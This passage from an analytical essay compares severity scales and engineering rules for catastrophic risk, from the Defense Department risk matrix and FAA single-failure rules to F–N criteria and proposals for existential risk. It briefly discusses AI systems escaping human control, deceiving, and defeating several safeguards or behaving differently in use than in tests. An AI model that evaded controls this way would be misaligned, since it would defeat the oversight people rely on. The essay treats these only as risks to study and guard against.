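| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
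| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

One death is the bottom of the Department of Defense's worst category but falls in the middle of this scale. The top level covers everything from a million deaths to 8 billion, and its definition includes "existential threat" as an alternative to a million deaths, not as a level above it. Saeri and colleagues' main text and the summary in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describe the top level using deaths, financial losses and civilization-scale harms as examples but omit the existential threat. A reader of the headline results could therefore easily miss that the top level includes extinction.

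These are the five risks with the highest average severity if nothing changes.

| Risk | Average severity, 1–5 | Chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
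| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between developers or states that tempts them to release unsafe systems. The experts gave the two the same average severity, but they put the chance of the worst outcome 4.9 percentage points higher for dangerous capabilities. Moving 4.9 points from level 5 to level 4 lowers the average by about 0.05, so the experts must have offset this by giving competitive dynamics less weight on the mild outcomes. The equal averages don't show whether the panel regarded the two differently, and because the intervals overlap, it may not have.

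Another pair of risks shows the effect on the ranking. Under pragmatic mitigation, the chance of catastrophe from AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, fell by 8 points to 9%, so it was about 17% before mitigation. False information made the top five with a starting chance of 12.8%, but misalignment did not make the list despite its higher starting chance.

On average, the surveyed experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and all 24 at least a 5% chance even with mitigation. Saeri and colleagues warn that these are averages of expert belief, not measured frequencies, that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that the percentages should not be added up. The threshold for a catastrophe matters at least as much as these caveats. They compare their results with forecasting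 tournaments that defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths and gave estimates for 2030 of between 0.01% and 0.35%. Part of the difference must come from who answered, but part comes from the survey's threshold, which is 800 times lower, at 1 million deaths.

### Anchors that may not match

An anchor describes what a level on the scale means, and a scale with ten kinds of harm needs ten anchors at each level that are about equally severe. Saeri and colleagues admit that their anchors may not be. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They tested the scale on six people who thought aloud as they used it, and they say that settling the anchors properly would take a separate Delphi study.

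The scale's monetary thresholds look further out of line with its death thresholds than the chosen example suggests. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. At the Department of Defense's $10 million per death, a million deaths would correspond to $10 trillion. A disaster could therefore reach the top level on cost with a hundredth of the loss implied by the death threshold. Hurricane Katrina, with fewer than 2,000 deaths and about $125 billion of damage, would be Catastrophic on this scale, although Wisakanto and colleagues use it as an example of level 3. So the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is far from equivalent to a 21.5% chance of a million deaths, and even further from a 21.5% chance of extinction.

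The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Severe ends at the first figure and Catastrophic starts at the second. Saeri and colleagues confirm that this is no misprint, and give a $50 billion loss as an example of one with no level. Catastrophic originally started at $10 billion, but in pilot testing they found that some risks already cost more than that each year, so they raised the threshold tenfold and left the top of Severe where it was. The property damage column has the same gap. A panellist who thought a $50 billion loss 10% likely had to assign that 10% to either Severe or Catastrophic. That choice could move their estimate for Catastrophic from 0% to 10% without any change in what they expected to happen. Ending Severe at $100 billion would have closed the gap.

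### What the average hides

The study's online dashboard turns each set of five percentages into one score. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* chart explains the method with an example in which a risk has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic. Multiplying each chance by the level's number and adding up gives

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

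If the 5% is the chance of a disaster that kills a million people, the expected deaths from that part alone are 50,000. If it is the chance of extinction, they are 400 million, or 8,000 times as many. The score is 2.55 in both cases, because both outcomes enter the sum as a 5.

Adding a sixth level for extinction would hardly help. The last term would become 0.05 × 6, and the score would rise only to 2.60. The levels are ordinal, but averaging them treats the step from a million deaths to human extinction as equal to the step from minor injuries to a few deaths.

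The average also lets small harms offset very large ones. Without its 5% chance of catastrophic harm, the example could have chances of 5% negligible, 50% minor, 30% substantial and 15% severe. The score would still be 2.55 (0.05 + 1.00 + 0.90 + 0.60), because a higher chance of non-fatal injuries makes up for the missing chance of catastrophe. The chart's other axis, the chance of substantial or worse harm, would fall only from 50% to 45%.

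Saeri and colleagues do publish the chance of a catastrophic outcome separately, and their main conclusions rest on it. They also report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level, so the average hides that disagreement as well as the worst outcome. Wisakanto and colleagues avoid averages for this reason. When an assessor rates several scenarios for one group of features, their workbook keeps the highest risk level. This prevents milder scenarios from diluting the worst one, but a system with one scenario at that level then looks the same as a system with ten.

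An open top level is much less of a problem for scales that rate only past harms, because no one would be left to rate human extinction. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, rates recorded incidents from 1 to 5 on a related scale.

### Severity and persistence

In a playbook to help governments prepare for AI systems that escape human control, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) add a second axis, persistence, instead of adding more levels of severity. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it unfolds, both by keeping the AI system from doing more damage and by halting the process it has already set off. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again.

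The two axes can come apart. A rogue program that nobody could delete but that only slowed computers slightly would be persistent and barely severe. With the two together, Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but possible, perhaps at great cost.
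- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

To see where published scenarios would fall, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They plotted these on a logarithmic scale:

position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

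The scale is logarithmic, with a cost of $1 at 0 and $550 trillion, the figure used for extinction, at 100. The Deviation level ends at 62, or about $1.4 billion. That is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion at which a 2011 assessment led by the US Department of Homeland Security counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, which is at 71, so all 12 are above Deviation, and four are extinctions.

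The persistence axis adds nothing to the graph. Stix and colleagues found persistence too difficult to price separately, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes, which puts every scenario on the diagonal. They argue that the two axes are nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios, since longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions generally cost more. That is plausible for blackouts but not for the undeletable program, whose low cost would also put it near the bottom on persistence. The argument would also fail for a permanent loss of human control amid prosperity, because the measured cost may be small. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature, so the graph omits the outcome that most needs a persistence axis.

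Persistence, as they define it, is also narrower than recoverability. If an AI system wrecked most of the world's power stations in one afternoon and engineers shut it down that evening, the immediate damage would end within hours, so persistence would be low. But the survivors might take generations to rebuild, or never manage it.

Even so, this is the only numerical scale here whose top category a disaster cannot reach by size alone. A war that killed 99% of people would be Bounded if somebody could still contain it. This makes the Bounded category very wide, running from $1.4 billion to almost $550 trillion, more than five orders of magnitude. At $10 million per life, 8 billion deaths would cost about 145 times the scale's $550 trillion endpoint.

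Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, report that Gomez (2025) counts losing control of an AI as a harm alongside death and financial loss, whatever its consequences. The more common view, which the Department of Defense shares, is that loss of control is only a dangerous state that may lead to harm. Gomez's position would let a severity scale include disempowerment even if nobody died. But Barrett and colleagues summarise the harm as psychological, which seems the wrong kind for this purpose, because a rater would look for distress, and people who had contentedly handed over every decision might feel none.

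Barrett and colleagues use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, an established hazard analysis method that starts with a list of the losses the analyst wants to prevent. The list may include extinction, economic collapse, authoritarian control or any other undesirable outcome, so it excludes no harm by definition, but it does not rank the losses.

### Single cut-offs in laws and company policy

Laws and company policies usually have one threshold instead of a scale. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological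 or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person committed it.

New York's legislature set a higher threshold when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The amended act, which applies from 1 January 2027, closely follows California's definition, and its threshold now also appears to be more than 50 people.

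The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The financial loss that these texts equate with harm to one person varies by a factor of about a thousand. California's figures imply about $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. OpenAI's imply about $100 million per person, if read as 2,000 people and $200 billion. The Delphi rubric implies $100,000. A purely financial disaster could therefore be catastrophic under one text and far below the threshold of another that looks stricter about deaths.

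A single cut-off puts every outcome above it in one category, but that matters less in a law than in a risk matrix. A legislature uses the threshold to decide which risks a developer must address, not to rank them, and extinction clearly exceeds 50 deaths. California's law also covers deliberate misuse, which the Department of Defense's definition of a mishap excludes.

California's threshold applies only to a "single incident", so it would not cover a thousand separate accidents that each killed ten people. Nor would it cover a gradual loss of human influence, which involves no incident and destroys no property. Stix and colleagues note that the act separately includes loss of control among the safety incidents that developers have to report. However, this applies only if the loss of control has caused death or bodily injury.

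### Whether more levels solve the problem

The table compares the top thresholds. The third column gives the number of tenfold steps from each threshold to the death of everyone alive.

| Scale or text | Where the top starts | Steps to 8 billion deaths | What the top still merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | 1 death or $10 million | 9.9 | A single accident and extinction |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | 8.2 | A large accident and extinction |
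| OpenAI (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | About 6.6 | A large terrorist attack and extinction |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion | 3.9 | A costly hurricane and extinction |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | 500 million deaths | 1.2 | A world war with survivors who rebuild, and extinction |
| Stix and colleagues | Maximal and permanent harm | None | Different permanent outcomes |
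| Bostrom | Crushing harm to nearly all future generations | Not a death count | Different permanent outcomes |

Adding levels solves most of the problem if severity is measured by the number of deaths. The scale doesn't need endless new levels, because a disaster can't kill more people than there are. Six levels are enough to keep an unlikely extinction from ranking below the likelier death of one person, and to shrink the top category from nearly ten tenfold steps to about one. The range left in that category is within the error of any estimate. No assessor could say in advance whether a pandemic would kill 400 million people or 600 million, even though the two figures fall in different levels.

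Adding higher death thresholds does not solve the problem for anyone who thinks extinction differs in kind from other mass deaths. Parfit's war that kills 99% of people and extinction are both far above 500 million deaths, and on this view the boundary that matters lies between 7.92 billion deaths and 8 billion. A seventh level for the death of everyone would separate the two. It would still miss a collapse from which the survivors never recover and a disempowerment in which nobody dies.

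The top level therefore needs a different test from the levels below it, such as whether people could still recover and change course. Stix and colleagues come closest to such a test, but their axis would have to measure recovery as well as interruption, and an assessor would have to judge it separately from cost. The judgement would be hard to check because there are no known past cases of permanent failure. Two competent teams might disagree about whether a given collapse was reversible, as philosophers do.

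A level added for existential outcomes would still group extinction, permanent collapse and permanent dystopia together. No further threshold could rank them, because the disagreement about which is worst is about values, not amounts.

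## Engineering rules in which severity limits what low probability can excuse

A longer severity scale separates extinction from a fatal car crash, but a low enough probability can still cancel the difference. On Wisakanto and colleagues' scale, a 1 in 10 billion chance of extinction can be rated risk level 0. Some engineers work under rules that limit how much a low probability can offset severity.

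Under a severity-dominant rule, the worst credible outcome sets the required action, and low probability can relax that requirement little or not at all. The term is descriptive and is not known to come from any single author. To test how far a rule fits this description, one can hold severity fixed and let the probability fall towards zero. The required effort also falls towards zero under a rule based on expected loss, but under a severity-dominant rule it stops at a minimum, or severity floor, that only eliminating the hazard can remove.

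### The floors already in MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense has two rules of this kind, both weak. The first is in its risk matrix, which rates a Catastrophic hazard at least Medium, however improbable, unless engineers eliminate it. But Critical and Marginal hazards also rate at least Medium, so extinction gets the same minimum rating as an injury that causes one lost workday. The minimum also doesn't change who accepts the risk, because the program manager accepts both Medium and Low risks.

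The second limit is the advice that relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment against Catastrophic or Critical hazards "should be avoided", which is weaker than a ban. The advice doesn't cover warning devices, which the department ranks one step higher, so a program could follow it by relying on an alarm alone. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, a page from a guide to defence purchasing, still prints an older ban on relying on written warnings alone, taken from an Air Force handbook of July 2000, so a reader who trusts it would think the current rule is stricter than it is.

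### Action Priority in the car industry

Car makers and their suppliers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways a part or process could fail and decides which to fix first. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, on severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection (how likely existing checks are to miss it). For decades teams multiplied the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

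Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection ratings gives them equal weight, so a lethal failure can get a low score if it is easy to detect. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced multiplication with Action Priority tables (AIAG, 2019). A team looks up its three ratings in a table and reads off a priority of High, Medium or Low. The tables give severity the most weight, then occurrence, then detection, according to *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, a presentation by AIAG's director of quality products (Gray, 2019).

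Here is an invented pair of failures. A badly placed clip lets a brake hose rub until it leaks, and a trim panel rattles.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Old score | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking brake hose | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| Rattling trim panel | 3 | 7 | 10 | 210 | Low |

The old score ranks the rattle first, whereas Action Priority ranks the brake hose first and requires no action on the rattle. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) gives a similar pair that tie at 120 under the old score.

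For a High rating, the team must either act or write down a strong justification for thinking its current controls are enough. For a Medium rating it should do one or the other, and for a Low rating it need not do either.

The tables also allow a failure of the highest severity, 10, to be rated Low. In the matrix that Barsalou prints, 18 of the 100 possible pairs of occurrence and detection ratings give such a failure a Low rating. Ten of the 18 have an occurrence rating of 1, which in practice means that the cause cannot arise, much like the Department of Defense's Eliminated level. In the other eight, the cause can arise, but the occurrence rating is 2 or 3 and the detection rating is 4 or better, so a rare lethal failure that the factory is likely to catch needs no further action. A failure that could end humanity would also get a severity of 10, so it could be rated Low in the same way.

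The industry's older method was stricter in one respect, since it required teams to attend to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its multiplied score (Quality Digest, 2020). *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such an override can matter. Nine medical physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario rated 63 ways radiotherapy could go wrong. The traditional method in their field, which selects the top quarter of multiplied scores plus everything with a severity of 8 or more, picked out 30 failures. Action Priority rated seven of those 30 Medium or High.

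Twelve of the 63 failures had a severity of 9, and Action Priority selected only one of them. The failures it did not select included a collision between the machine and a patient, and a treatment plan calculated for the wrong radiation energy.

The size of the gap depends on the scoring. For this comparison, Rangel and colleagues used the highest severity but the lowest occurrence that any of the nine had given, which favours a Low rating. When they used the worst score on every scale, Action Priority selected 38 failures and the traditional method 30. They also used a rating scale from their own field. Kornek and Bert (2024), in *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy*, warn that the automotive table needs review before anyone uses it with different scales. Rangel and colleagues regard the shorter list as an advantage because it saves work and changed less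 when the scores changed.

Action Priority appeals partly because it saves work. In Barsalou's simulation of 10,000 random ratings, 3,199 were High under Action Priority, while 5,141 had a multiplied score of at least 100, a common threshold for action. Kornek and Bert simulated teams that kept adding random improvements until every failure was acceptable. The teams needed 1.7 improvements per failure under Action Priority and 3.6 under the multiplied score. Giving severity more weight need not add work to a safety program, provided that the table requires no action on most mild failures.

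### The single-failure rule for airliners

Airliner certification uses a much stronger rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures by their effect on the aircraft. The worst class is catastrophic, which the Code of Federal Regulations (*14 C.F.R. § 25.4*) defines as a failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable". Separately, no single failure may cause it. This second requirement does not depend on probability. Under the FAA's compliance guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, engineers must assume that any single element can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability".

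The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines an extremely improbable condition as one not expected to occur in the operating life of all airplanes of a type. The encyclopedia article *AC 25.1309-1* gives the usual numerical equivalent, an average probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour.

Suppose a valve controls something the aircraft cannot fly without, and a manufacturer considers two designs, again with invented figures. Design A has one valve, with an estimated chance of failure of one in a trillion per hour. Design B has two valves, each with a chance of one in 100,000 per hour, and the aircraft crashes only if both fail. If the valves fail independently, the chance of losing both in a one-hour flight is one in 10 billion. Both designs meet the numerical requirement, and A's estimated risk is a hundred times lower than B's, but the FAA can certify only B.

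The ban makes sense because nobody could check the estimate for design A. If a part runs for n hours without failing, its true failure rate is below about 3/n per hour, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours therefore takes 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 valves on a test bench would accumulate in about four months. Showing a rate of one per trillion hours would take 3 trillion hours. And if a hidden defect makes A's valve fail anyway, design A crashes, while design B still has a valve.

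Design B depends on the two valves being independent. The FAA treats any set of failures that engineers cannot show to be independent as a single failure, so if both valves share a power supply, losing the power counts as one failure. A valve may also fail without anyone noticing, and the aircraft may then fly for months with only one working valve. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in effect since 26 September 2024, requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe caused by two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The FAA acknowledged that its earlier rules had not prevented it from certifying an aircraft with such a weakness. It also applies the ban on single failures to wiring, in 14 CFR 25.1709.

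The ban applies only to conditions classified as catastrophic. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight control function called MCAS could push the nose down based on one sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, so the ban did not apply. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. A severity-dominant rule relies less on estimating probability and more on judging severity, which engineers can also get wrong.

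### Safety standards for nuclear weapons

An accidental nuclear explosion is the closest that any established engineering rule comes to an existential hazard. The Department of Defense does not leave it to the matrix in MIL-STD-882E. It has four separate safety standards for nuclear weapon systems, set out in its Directive 3150.02, and each calls for "positive measures", meaning design features, procedures or other controls that serve safety or security. The measures must:

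- prevent weapons that are involved in accidents, or that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear yield
- prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without authority
- prevent inadvertent arming, launching or release in all normal and credible abnormal environments
- keep weapons adequately secure.

None of the four mentions probability, so a designer cannot skip the measures by arguing that a fire on the loading ramp is very unlikely. The list also covers deliberate acts, which MIL-STD-882E's definition of a mishap and the FAA's guidance on failures both leave out.

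Designers still use probability to decide how good the safety measures have to be. Criteria dating from 1968 limit the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million for each accident or other abnormal exposure. For a stockpile of 4,000 weapons, the first limit allows a combined chance of about 1 in 250,000 over their lifetimes.

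The designers meet these targets with an approach similar to the airliner rule. In a modern American warhead, a device called a strong link blocks the electrical energy needed for detonation until it receives a distinctive signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A weak link, such as a capacitor that fails at a fairly low temperature, is meant to disable the warhead in a fire before the heat breaks down the strong link. The weapon's safety then depends mainly on known physical properties, which engineers can test by heating, crushing and electrifying the parts.

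Earlier weapons had weaker safeguards. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a weapons safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident in 1969 and concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Because the switch worked, the accident would not appear in a record of accidental detonations, but a reviewer who asked whether one failure could have led to disaster would see the problem.

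### F–N criteria

Another kind of rule takes probability into account at every severity, but lowers the permitted probability as the death toll rises. An F–N criterion limits the frequency F, usually per year, of accidents that kill N or more people. Regulators apply such limits to chemical plants, dams, pipelines and similar sites. Because F includes all accidents that kill at least N people, an engineer can plot a site's whole range of accidents as one falling curve and check whether it crosses the limit.

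The two best-known limits are British and Dutch. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), proposed to treat an accident that kills 50 or more people in a single event as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That is a single point, not a line. Engineers usually extend it by assuming that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, which gives

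F(N) = 0.01 / N per year

The formula reproduces the benchmark, since 0.01/50 is 1 in 5,000, but the slope is an added assumption. The benchmark alone would fit any slope. The Dutch government published a formula, for accidents that kill at least ten people around a hazardous site:

F(N) = 0.001 / N² per year

Under the Dutch rule, an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. The authorities later treated this as a guide value, which a local council could exceed if it explained why.

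Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills ten people and a 1 in a million chance of one that kills 100. The plant easily passes the British line, which allows 1 in 1,000 for ten deaths and 1 in 10,000 for 100, but both of its risks are ten times the Dutch value.

The two formulas permit the following annual frequencies. The rows for a million or more deaths are far outside the range either formula was meant to cover.

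| Deaths, N or more | British benchmark extended, 0.01/N | Dutch value, 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 8 billion | About 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | About 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |

No accident can kill more people than there are, so F in the last row is the permitted frequency of extinction. It is about 10⁻¹² a year on the British line and about 10⁻²³ a year on the Dutch one.

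The extended lines correct a misranking in MIL-STD-882E without adding severity levels. Its matrix rates an extinction hazard at 1 in 10 million only Medium, but a single death at 1 in 200 High. If both figures are yearly, the single death is within the British line, which allows one fatal accident per century, while the extinction hazard exceeds the line by a factor of 80,000.

### Why the extended lines are doubtful

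The British benchmark, set at 50 deaths, is more than eight orders of magnitude below extinction. The Health and Safety Executive based it on what people seemed prepared to tolerate from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which doesn't show what frequency of extinction anyone would tolerate. The choice of slope matters little near 50 deaths but largely determines the tolerable frequency at 8 billion. The two formulas differ by a factor of 500 at 50 deaths and by a factor of 80 billion at extinction.

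The results are also far too small to check. An event with a chance of 1.3 × 10⁻¹² a year would happen on average once in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. Natural risk already exceeds that limit. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million per century, or one in 100 million a year, which is 8,000 times the British figure. The lines were meant for risks that a site operator creates, so the comparison does not refute them, but an operator's calculation could hardly mean much at that scale, because the chance that it contains a mistake would be billions of times larger than the number it produced.

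A limit per site also fails to account for total risk, which was Hegna's complaint about MIL-STD-882E. A thousand laboratories that each stayed just within the British limit would together pose about a thousand times the risk it allows. Separate limits are reasonable for chemical plants, since each has different neighbours, but every laboratory that could cause extinction threatens the same people.

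Even within their normal range, F–N limits can produce odd decisions. Evans and Verlander argued in *Risk Analysis* in 1997 that judging risks by such lines is incoherent, and recommended weighing expected harm instead. Suppose one plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and has a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The plant fails the extended British line, although its expected deaths are only 0.015 a year. A second plant that sits exactly on the line for every death toll up to 1,000 passes, although its expected deaths are about 0.075 a year, five times as many.

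N is a count of deaths, so an F–N limit misses the same outcomes as any severity scale based on deaths. If lost future lives counted as deaths, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives would lower the British limit to 10⁻¹⁸ a year and the Dutch one to 10⁻³⁵. The philosophical disagreement about future people would then change the limit by six to twelve orders of magnitude.

### What made the rules workable

These rules share three conditions: engineers know how the system can fail, the harm has a limit, and someone can test the design. Some existential hazards meet these conditions much better than others, as this rough classification shows.

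| Hazard | Known failure paths | Bounded harm | Testable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental launch of a nuclear missile | Mostly | Only if no war follows | Yes, for the weapon and its controls |
| Escape of a deadly engineered virus | Mostly, up to the escape | No | Yes, for the containment |
| An AI system that evades human control | Partly | No | Partly |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | No single design exists |

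The failure paths matter most. An FMEA team starts from a list of parts and functions, and Barsalou notes that even with this list, the method deals poorly with failures that need several events at once. The FAA had the same difficulty with software that ties many aircraft systems together. In 1998 a working group warned that techniques for simpler systems might not cover such software, and the agency added requirements for how developers specify, check and integrate their designs. Gradual disempowerment has no faulty part for an FMEA team to list.

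Whether harm is bounded matters less than it seems, because a ban does not depend on the exact size of the disaster. The FAA treats the loss of a 100-seat aircraft and a 500-seat aircraft alike, and an engineer applying the single-failure rule needs to know only that an outcome belongs in the worst class. The numerical allowances, however, do depend on harm being bounded. Regulators arrived at one in a billion per flight hour by starting from a record of about one serious accident per million hours, attributing a tenth of those to aircraft systems, and dividing that share among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft. There is no record of extinctions from which to start a similar calculation, and no one could correct the allowance after a first failure.

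Engineers can justify treating two ordinary valves as independent because they can test each one and then look for shared causes of failure. The same approach works for a laboratory's air filters and airlocks. It works less well against an opponent who studies the safeguards, such as a thief trying to steal a warhead or an AI system capable enough to find a way past several controls. Such an opponent could be the common cause that defeats all of them, and under the FAA's definition the whole set would then count as one failure. An AI system may also behave differently in use than it did in tests.

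A ban on single failures could therefore apply to any existential hazard that could arise through a physical system whose design needs approval. An authority would not need to estimate the chance of extinction before requiring that no single mistake, fault or person be able to release a dangerous pathogen or launch a missile. The United States already applies a version of this to nuclear weapons through its two-person rule, which prevents anyone from having access to a weapon alone.

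## Proposed rules that put existential severity ahead of probability

Severity floors work for aircraft and warheads because engineers know most of the ways those systems can fail. Philosophers, statisticians and legal scholars have proposed rules for a harder case, in which humanity could end and nobody can estimate the probability well. Four notable proposals all give severity more weight than a risk matrix does, but they use probability in very different ways.

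### The four proposals

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for the world, not as a complete morality. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a Forethought article that disputes the rule, quotes his earlier, stronger claim that for risk-neutral utilitarians who count total welfare, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

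Maxipok still uses probability, but only the total chance of existential catastrophe, and everything else only breaks ties. Suppose a government can either cut the chance of extinction by one in a million or save a million people from a famine. Maxipok favours cutting the risk. In expectation, that saves only 8,000 of the people now alive, but 10 billion lives if Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives are included.

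Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) go further in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They argue that if an action has a suspected risk of severe global harm to health or the environment, nobody should take it until scientists are nearly certain that it is safe, and that those who want to act carry the burden of proof. They treat the principle as decisive only for "ruin", a term from probability and insurance for an unrecoverable loss, such as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and can't return to the game.

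Taleb and colleagues give two reasons for treating ruin differently from other harm. First, small risks accumulate with repetition. If a project carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin and people repeat it each time they survive, the total chance of ruin passes 50% after about 6,900 rounds. Second, they add up destruction over all the time it lasts, so permanent destruction counts as infinite harm. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinite harm is also infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

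Taleb and colleagues confine the precautionary principle to harm that can spread through a connected system, as a pandemic does, and that comes mostly from rare, enormous events. They leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost–benefit analysis, because the damage from an accident is local and well studied. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which can cross-breed with wild plants and which people eat in many foods. The crop example is less convincing than the general rule, because it shows that any harm could be widespread but not that it could be total.

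Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, proposes a milder rule, under which it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gives three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later, and risk, where people can put a probability on the outcome, differs from uncertainty, where they can't. In a companion article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he adds that when regulators don't know the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm, they should buy an "option", paying something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later.

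Only one of the four proposals includes a number. Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, starts from three obligations to future generations, which he calls fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options. He concludes that the acceptable risk of extinction is at or below 10⁻²⁰. Ord's estimate of the risk from asteroids and comets, about one in a million per century, is a hundred trillion times higher, so the world exceeds Tonn's limit even without any risk from technology. Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, describe the risk over 1,000 years by lower and upper probabilities instead of single figures, and set out six levels of action for a society that is over the limit.

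### An Existential column in the matrix

The simplest way to put these ideas into the Department of Defense's matrix is to add a fifth severity category, Existential, for outcomes from which humanity could never recover. The category would be a new column, and engineers would rate every hazard in it High unless they had eliminated it.

| Probability level | Existential (new) | Catastrophic (current) |
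|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High |
| B Probable | High | High |
| C Occasional | High | High |
| D Remote | High | Serious |
| E Improbable | High | Medium |
| F Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Only the Remote and Improbable ratings differ from those in the Catastrophic column. Those two levels matter because people running a program will nearly always estimate the chance of ending humanity at well under one in a thousand. A program manager could no longer accept an Improbable extinction hazard, which would need the same senior signature and user agreement as any other High risk.

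The column doesn't match any of the four proposals exactly.

| Proposal | How people would use probability | Effect on the Existential column |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | To compare options by their total chance of existential catastrophe | Its hazards come before all others, the likeliest first |
| Taleb and colleagues | Only to ask whether ruin is possible | Nobody may accept a hazard that is not Eliminated |
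| Sunstein | As usual where it is known, with extra caution where it is not | Stricter ratings, above all where no reliable estimate exists |
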